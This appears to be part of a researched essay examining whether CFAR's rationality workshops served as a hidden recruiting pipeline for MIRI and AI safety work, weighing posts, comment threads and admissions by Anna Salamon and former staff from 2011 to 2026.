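One commenter said CFAR was admitting, now that it had built up a base of people who liked it, that AI safety had been its "endgame all along". The wording about planning backwards shows that the motive predated the announcement. But "partly" leaves room for other motives, and Salamon did not say which decisions this one had shaped. The AI safety motive may have led to the programmes for AI researchers but had little effect on a class about gym clothes and email. An organisation with a hidden plan could have published the same post, and so could one whose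 founders had disagreed for years until one side prevailed. The admission about Smith and Galef fits the second case better, but the post alone doesn't show what the earlier workshops were for.

The post is much stronger evidence against concealment for the years after 2016, because anyone who looked CFAR up on LessWrong could then learn that AI safety was its top priority. Critics who allege concealment in those years have to explain why this disclosure was not enough.

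### Donors and the case for two organisations

The most developed objection came from a lawyer who had attended one of the first minicamps in 2011 and now worked on homelessness. The lawyer had been making modest annual donations to CFAR but expected to stop. The lawyer argued that if CFAR officially held that AI risk was the most important cause, and its staff worked and socialised mostly with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported that view. Even perfectly honest staff, in the lawyer's view, would learn only from people who thought much as they did.

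The lawyer also worried that nobody could check the results. Only technical experts could judge progress on AI risk, whereas anyone can look up the global temperature, and a campaigner against nuclear proliferation can count the warheads secured. If CFAR trained the best of those experts, there might be few left who were willing to say it had failed.

The lawyer thought seminars for AI researchers were a good idea alongside general ones. Devoting all of CFAR's effort to them, rather than half, might mean four a quarter instead of two. The lawyer believed that CFAR would lose more than this by missing out on techniques that people with other interests would have invented, and that full specialisation would therefore increase AI risk.

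A defender of the change replied that, besides more seminars, it would let people make plans that depend on one another, because they would all know that the others were dedicated to AI safety. Such plans are harder to make if CFAR presents itself as neutral. The benefit is real, but it doesn't address the lawyer's worry that staff would favour convenient methods. If anything, people who rely on one another's commitment have more reason to avoid arguments that weaken it. The continued general workshops addressed the worry better, because they kept bringing in people with other interests.

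A second donor had held back for years because CFAR seemed biased in the causes it pushed. Now that CFAR had "come out of the closet", the donor would not give it one cent, but offered to fund a neutral institute more generously. Others took the announcement well. Academian, who had designed a game for practising probability estimates, supported it wholeheartedly and thought it was high time CFAR gave up some breadth for more direct impact. One reader planned to keep donating, and another felt "a lot of relief" that CFAR would be transparent about its goals.

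The relieved reader also wondered whether CFAR would now attract fewer people to the Bay Area, and summed up its earlier role as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk". That matches the critics' case, but it was a friendly reader's impression. Someone else in the thread wasn't sure how much of the movement to the Bay Area was due to CFAR and how much to programming.

A prospective MIRI donor asked whether to give to CFAR instead. Salamon called both "very good buys" and hoped donors as a group would support each, though she expected the case for MIRI to be more straightforward. In this exchange, at least, she encouraged funding MIRI, but openly and to someone who already planned to do so.

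The reader who had objected to the note suggested that a new organisation take on reasoning about AI while CFAR stayed general, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from the charity evaluator GiveWell rather than replacing its direction. The split would protect students from pressure to accept the community's consensus on AI without thinking it through. Salamon guessed that there was too little money and staff to run a good standalone rationality organisation. The reader guessed that there was enough, expected any shortage to end within a few years, and thought that the general organisation should keep the CFAR name because it was more valuable there.

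### Galef's departure

Salamon's closest equivalent to a second organisation was Convergence, a small project of Galef's. It would hold conversations between effective altruists and sympathetic people in technology and universities, using "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for a point that would change both their minds. The project would start under CFAR's auspices but "not have opinions on AI". The reader was glad to hear of it but found it too specialised to settle most of the concerns.

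Galef stepped down as CFAR's president at the end of 2016. Salamon replaced her, and Pete Michaud succeeded Salamon as executive director. Convergence became the Update Project, which Galef described as helping decision-makers form more accurate models, especially of strategies for doing a lot of good.

The timing of Galef's departure suggests a link with the new mission, since she had wanted CFAR to stay neutral. But the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* gives no reason for it beyond the new project, and Smith, who had also wanted CFAR to stay neutral, was still an instructor in January 2018.

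## What critics said and how CFAR answered

RationalWiki, whose volunteer editors criticise pseudoscience and fringe ideas, has had an article on LessWrong since May 2010, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. In a March 2021 copy of that article, *LessWrong*, the editors described the blog's readers as essentially transhumanist, meaning they hope to overcome human limits through technology. They wrote that the community emphasised rationality "in order to attract those who might otherwise be skeptical of apocalyptic AI". They also called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and fundraising. SIAI is an old abbreviation for MIRI.

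Both remarks are about a free blog. All the editors wrote about CFAR is that it grew out of discussions about rationality, researches how to teach it, and holds retreats and summer camps. They did not accuse CFAR of recruiting through paid workshops, and no other RationalWiki page is known to contain that accusation.

The editors cited a June 2011 copy of MIRI's achievements page for the remark about recruitment. They also quoted MIRI's 2009 tax return, which described LessWrong as an introduction to the kind of careful thinking needed for choosing charities and building safe AI. MIRI therefore saw the blog as serving its mission, but both documents predate CFAR's workshops, so neither can show what the workshops were for. The article doesn't try to be neutral, and much of it is mocking. Still, the editors noted that some critics suspected deception, but wrote that the leading members' interest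 in AI did not make the site's essays any less useful.

### The "MIRI funnel" exchange

The charge against CFAR itself comes from people on LessWrong. In 2017 the user cousin_it wrote that "the funnel idea was there from the beginning" in the slogan about raising the sanity waterline, and that CFAR could count as part of it. Another user, sunwillrise, later quoted this against CFAR. The comment was an outsider's impression and not a complaint. If anything, cousin_it thought the funnel did too little, writing that these efforts were mostly outreach, that MIRI's people may never have consciously tried to turn the resulting status into research, and that it would be worth asking how to do so.

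A more informative exchange took place in October 2021, when Jessica Taylor published a long post about her experience at and around MIRI and CFAR. She had joined MIRI seven months after her CFAR workshop. Zoe Curzi's account of Leverage, another group that had run workshops, prompted the post. LessWrong's index of posts about CFAR, *Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, shows 949 comments under Taylor's post, nearly three times as many as under any other post listed.

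One commenter guessed that CFAR was now "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and only 40% something else", but added that this could be wrong. Salamon replied that this description had been true for the last few years, with an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but was no longer true.

Another reader was confused that people in the thread agreed CFAR and MIRI were completely different organisations, when Salamon had apparently agreed that CFAR was a funnel into MIRI. A former staff member tried to reconcile the two claims by saying that CFAR's role had changed over time. CFAR had mostly not been a funnel before AIRCS, which began as a more or less independent project that sometimes borrowed CFAR's logistical support. By this account, CFAR then put more and more effort into AIRCS, until it was one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. During the pandemic, the former staff member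 said, CFAR did so little public work that it was neither a funnel nor clearly anything else.

Salamon expected CFAR to be less of a funnel for MIRI in future, now that MIRI no longer needed AIRCS. She still wanted to run similar workshops if other groups would help pay for them or lend researchers.

The reader accepted the explanation but objected to how Salamon had first put it. They called a denial that held only for October 2021 "useless in a misleading (though probably not intentional way)", because outsiders wanted to know whether the criticism had been true. This is a fair complaint, since someone skimming the thread would have seen a CFAR founder say "it is not true now" and could easily have missed that she had just conceded the point for the years when CFAR was busiest.

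It is harder to say how much she conceded. The 60% was a guess, and CFAR reported that AIRCS took about a third of staff time in 2019. MSFP and the scouting at ordinary workshops would raise the total, but nobody in the exchange tried to add it up. The 60% also describes CFAR as a whole, so most of the recruiting could have happened in free programmes whose participants knew what they were for. In that case, customers of the mainline workshops had much less to complain about.

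### What CFAR said in 2019 and 2022

CFAR's staff had publicly described their aims two years before Taylor's post, in a question session they held on LessWrong on 19 December 2019. When someone asked about CFAR's purpose, one staff member replied that the closest description they could offer was the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios", which the staff had been joking about as a new name for some months. A singularity scenario is one in which AI far beyond human ability transforms the world. The staff member wrote that thinking about such scenarios is typically more disorienting than losing a deeply held childhood religion, and that people who attempt it keep making the same mistakes, so it helps to have an institution that passes on what earlier people learned.

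The staff also spoke of recruiting and education for AI alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend), but said they did not want to do only that. In 2016 Salamon had presented the new focus as improving the thinking of people already working on AI safety. By 2019 CFAR openly counted recruitment as part of its work.

In *Comment reply* (June 2022), Salamon wrote that CFAR had based its decisions to keep or drop classes largely on how useful the staff felt they were, and too rarely on whether they helped anyone make lasting progress on an outside problem. She had hoped AI safety would provide that test, but it had not done so well enough.

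One reader thought this was predictable because work on AI safety gives little quick feedback, so discussing it at a rationality camp would pull people away from reality. Another wrote that a political question is a poor subject for learning to reason, especially if the instructors think they already know the answer. This second reader didn't know how open CFAR had been about mixing training with "AI-Safety evangelism".

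Salamon disagreed with the first reader. She wrote that people sometimes get usable feedback by asking whether they are making progress on what intelligence is, and that this had improved CFAR's classes. She thought the two kinds of research went well together as long as people had pure motives and weren't seeking influence or the appearance of progress. That is a lot to assume, since CFAR's donors wanted recruits.

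Salamon came closest to accepting the critics' case further down in the comments, where a reader had described CFAR's mission as bringing rationality to the masses. She replied that this had never been much of its mission. Since 2012, she said, CFAR had mainly taught fairly small sets of people who might greatly benefit the world, "e.g. by contributing to AI safety", or who would enrich a community containing such people.

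Several readers were astonished, and one quoted CFAR's early website, where CFAR wrote of building a community of "tens of thousands" and of the economic, political and technological future of society. The reader wrote that if this was not a plan to make the general population more rational, the statements looked deceptive, and probably not by accident. Another reader thought the same passages described a plan for a small group of clever people who would then benefit everyone else.

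Salamon first answered that the phrase about the sanity waterline usually means reaching millions, which CFAR hadn't been trying to do. She then corrected herself, saying that in the earliest discussions the founders had hoped to reach hundreds of thousands of people through clubs and schools. Yudkowsky had tried to write a lesson on sunk costs that a meetup could just read aloud. By the first camps of 2012, the founders had mostly moved to teaching people who were willing to pay and practise.

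She also agreed that CFAR's public statements had been deceptive, "in a fairly common but nevertheless bad way". The staff had conflicting aims and avoided contradicting anyone who hoped CFAR would pursue a particular aim. When they wrote fundraising posts, they asked what would sound good and be true, rather than what they would commit to.

A colleague who had also spoken publicly for CFAR said this description did not fit their own statements or most of Salamon's. Someone who worked there from 2017 to 2021 recalled that staff had tried many times to agree on priorities and had largely failed, and that some had mainly wanted to make the wider public more rational. These replies are evidence against a secret plan shared by the staff, but customers would have been misled whether CFAR was hiding its priorities or had never settled them.

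Salamon's comment about money addresses the recruiting accusation more directly. She had liked charging for workshops because it made CFAR answerable to the people it taught rather than to a sponsor who wanted to change how others thought. She admitted that this was ironic, since she now saw problems in helping MIRI and taking money from AI-risk donors while teaching "rationality hobbyists who weren't necessarily looking for that". By 2019, most of CFAR's income came from grants, so it was largely in the position she had wanted to avoid.

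She also listed what she and some colleagues had been doing alongside their sincere efforts to teach. They had tried to bring in people unusually likely to help the world and to influence them toward things CFAR thought would help. They had also drawn people into ways of finding meaning that made them "easier to influence and control", though she said she would not have put it that way at the time.

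That is a more serious admission than saying CFAR recruited, because critics had mostly accused it of steering people, and she was describing something that made them easier to steer. But she was judging in hindsight, having changed her mind about such organisations in 2020, and she gave no example of a participant this had happened to. She still thought CFAR had taught many people useful skills.

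The harshest accusation in the thread was second-hand. A commenter remembered Qiaochu Yuan, who had reviewed a CFAR workshop in 2013, writing on Twitter that a camp for mathematics olympiad students promised general reasoning skills but was really meant to manipulate them into AI safety research. The commenter could not find Yuan's posts. This is weak evidence, and it concerns a programme for teenagers rather than the paid workshops.

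### The relaunch and Sabien's warning

CFAR announced in September 2025 that it would resume workshops after about five years of "hibernation". It planned two four-and-a-half-day pilots, one in California in November and one near Austin, Texas, in January. Fees ran from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income. Most of the classes were old, and Salamon wanted the workshops to feel like a convention for rationality hobbyists.

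In the comments, Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, warned people not to go. He had come to believe that certain staff did not reliably put participants first and had "various agendas (which were often not made explicit)", of which AI was only one. He estimated that at least 95% of participants had no problem, and said the others were people the staff thought they could use in some interesting way.

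CFAR can't answer this version of the recruiting charge with its overall figures, because it could serve nearly all participants well and still exploit the few it most wanted to recruit. Sabien added that satisfied participants would be poor witnesses to how staff had treated the rest. He worked at CFAR for three years and overlapped with much of the current staff, so he was in a position to know. But he declined to give details, and one commenter objected that without them nobody could judge the charge or answer it. Sabien replied that he was being as specific as his constraints allowed.

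Salamon denied it. She wrote that she had felt a duty of care toward participants. When she had an agenda, such as AI safety recruiting, that was relevant to her dealings with someone, she wrote, "I generally shared it with them." She regretted how CFAR had shaped the community's shared opinions, but not how it had treated individuals. Someone pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than those who don't, though others trust them more. Salamon accepted that this might be true.

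Another person who had worked with her agreed with her account and described AIRCS, whose website explicitly stated its recruiting purpose. About a quarter of the programme was Circling, an exercise in which people tell one another what they are feeling in the moment. Staff could spend days in deep personal conversation with a participant and then decide fairly quickly, in a staff meeting, not to select them. The former colleague wrote that this could feel callous and that staff discussed it at the time, but knew of no participant whom staff had exploited or treated badly. Recruiting could be awkward to combine with helping people through their problems, even when it was fully disclosed.

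In late December 2025, CFAR published a longer account as part of a fundraising appeal, *CFAR's 2025/6 Updates and Fundraiser*. In the introduction, CFAR (2025) claimed "a significant role in the formation of the rationality and AI safety communities". In the main post, Salamon recalled people getting "pulled into some sort of magic near our classes" and in some cases moving to the Bay Area to work at MIRI. About 1,900 guests had attended programmes of four and a half days or longer, with repeat guests counted each time.

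She also explained who had paid for it. According to CFAR, a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from AI-risk donors. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or, to a lesser extent, for other AI safety work, or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. Many customers came from effective altruism and were less reluctant to pay the fee because they had heard that the workshops would make them better at doing good. A connection to AI safety may have been part of the attraction for them.

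Salamon described her own behaviour here, whereas most of the earlier evidence about scouting came from staff describing CFAR in general terms. She said she had been frightened about AI all the time and was at the workshops partly to "make progress" on it. She thought the participants most worth her attention, and most worth inviting back, were mainly those who might do good work on AI safety. The traits she listed were skill in mathematics or computer science and "thinking in MIRI-ish ways". She also favoured people likely to donate to CFAR or an effective altruism organisation, or to help run CFAR's alumni community. She said she was too tired to take much interest in anyone else's skills.

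Leah, who was an instructor for a year in CFAR's early period, remembered it differently in the comments. She said some colleagues were clearly there because they thought it was their best way to reduce existential risk. That wasn't her reason, and existential risk had much less effect on how she saw the curriculum and the choice of participants. She used to say she taught "defensive driving for your brain". What participants got may therefore have depended a good deal on which instructor they spent time with.

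In 2025 Salamon had a reason to make the old CFAR look bad, because she was asking for money for a new one. But she also admitted things that would put off some donors, and her account of how she judged participants fits CFAR's 2017 impact report.

### CFAR's position in 2026

In the same fundraising post, Salamon wrote that CFAR no longer worked backwards from "help recruit people to AI safety work" or from persuading anyone about AI policy. She called the relation between AI safety and her own motives "complicated". She promised to review CFAR's principles every three months and to say publicly if they changed. She also said she would rather close CFAR than go back to its old ways of raising money.

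CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and the November workshop had lost $28,400. It expected to run about four mainline workshops in 2026 and lose roughly $130,600 on them. It also expected a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major donor in the earlier period, so its funding sources had not completely changed.

On 16 June 2026, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced CFAR's next workshop in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*. It was to run from 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. CFAR said the workshop would combine classics such as goal factoring with new material, as the two workshops since its relaunch had. Neither the announcement nor CFAR's home page, as it stood in August, mentions AI. On the home page, CFAR said it had "declared narrative bankruptcy" after its earlier workshops and invited visitors to bring their complaints about rationalists.

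CFAR had also left AI out of an announcement in 2013. This time, however, the announcement linked to Salamon's post about the new workshops, and she had publicly disowned recruitment as a goal. Whether the workshops avoid recruiting depends on what the instructors do once people arrive.

### What a paying participant could have known

A customer in 2013 would have found little about AI in CFAR's advertising. The passages that critics later quoted from the early website are about accurate predictions, self-deception and motivation. People who followed LessWrong could have learned more from the announcement of the 2011 camp, which gave a frank account of why MIRI was paying. LessWrong also lists two January 2012 posts by Yudkowsky, one advertising a job writing the rationality curriculum and the other asking readers to name the new organisation. Muehlhauser announced CFAR's website there that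 July, while he was running MIRI.

But CFAR was already selling to people who did not follow the blog. Its fundraising post from the end of 2013, which staff quoted in the 2019 question session, said that the workshops now worked for people with no previous exposure to rationality, and gave a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher as examples. Such people had little reason to look up MIRI. The criticism about disclosure is strongest for them, although they were also the least likely to interest anyone recruiting mathematicians.

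By 2015 the connection was easier to find. In December 2014 a LessWrong user had posted a link to a Harper's Magazine article that covered LessWrong, MIRI and CFAR together. CFAR announced the first MSFP in April 2015, and in July the Future of Life Institute recommended it for a grant in an AI safety funding round. A customer who searched for CFAR could have learned from these sources that it worked with MIRI and trained future AI researchers, but not that an instructor at an ordinary workshop might be assessing them for the same purpose. Kahn's article, with Salamon's remark about proselytising, didn't appear until January 2016.

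In April 2016 Salamon advertised "Several free CFAR summer programs on rationality and AI safety" on LessWrong, eight months before she announced CFAR's new focus. From that December, CFAR's website had a mission statement that named AI safety, and in January 2017 CFAR added case studies of its effect on existential risk. By December 2019 the site carried the slogan "Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future", which refers to the cause only indirectly. So after 2016, a customer who read beyond the workshop page could have known what CFAR cared about most.

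It was still hard to know how this affected the workshop itself. Salamon says she generally told people when she was interested in recruiting them, while Sabien says staff often did not make their agendas explicit. Both could be right, since she was speaking mostly of herself and he of several staff members. The 2017 impact report showed that staff judged which applicants were promising, but a customer would have had to read a long document written for donors to learn this. Salamon also wrote in 2025 that she used to handle public criticism partly by withholding information about how CFAR worked, so that people could not criticise its plans. She did not say that this included recruiting. Her list of what made a participant worth inviting back appeared more than five years after the last of the old workshops.
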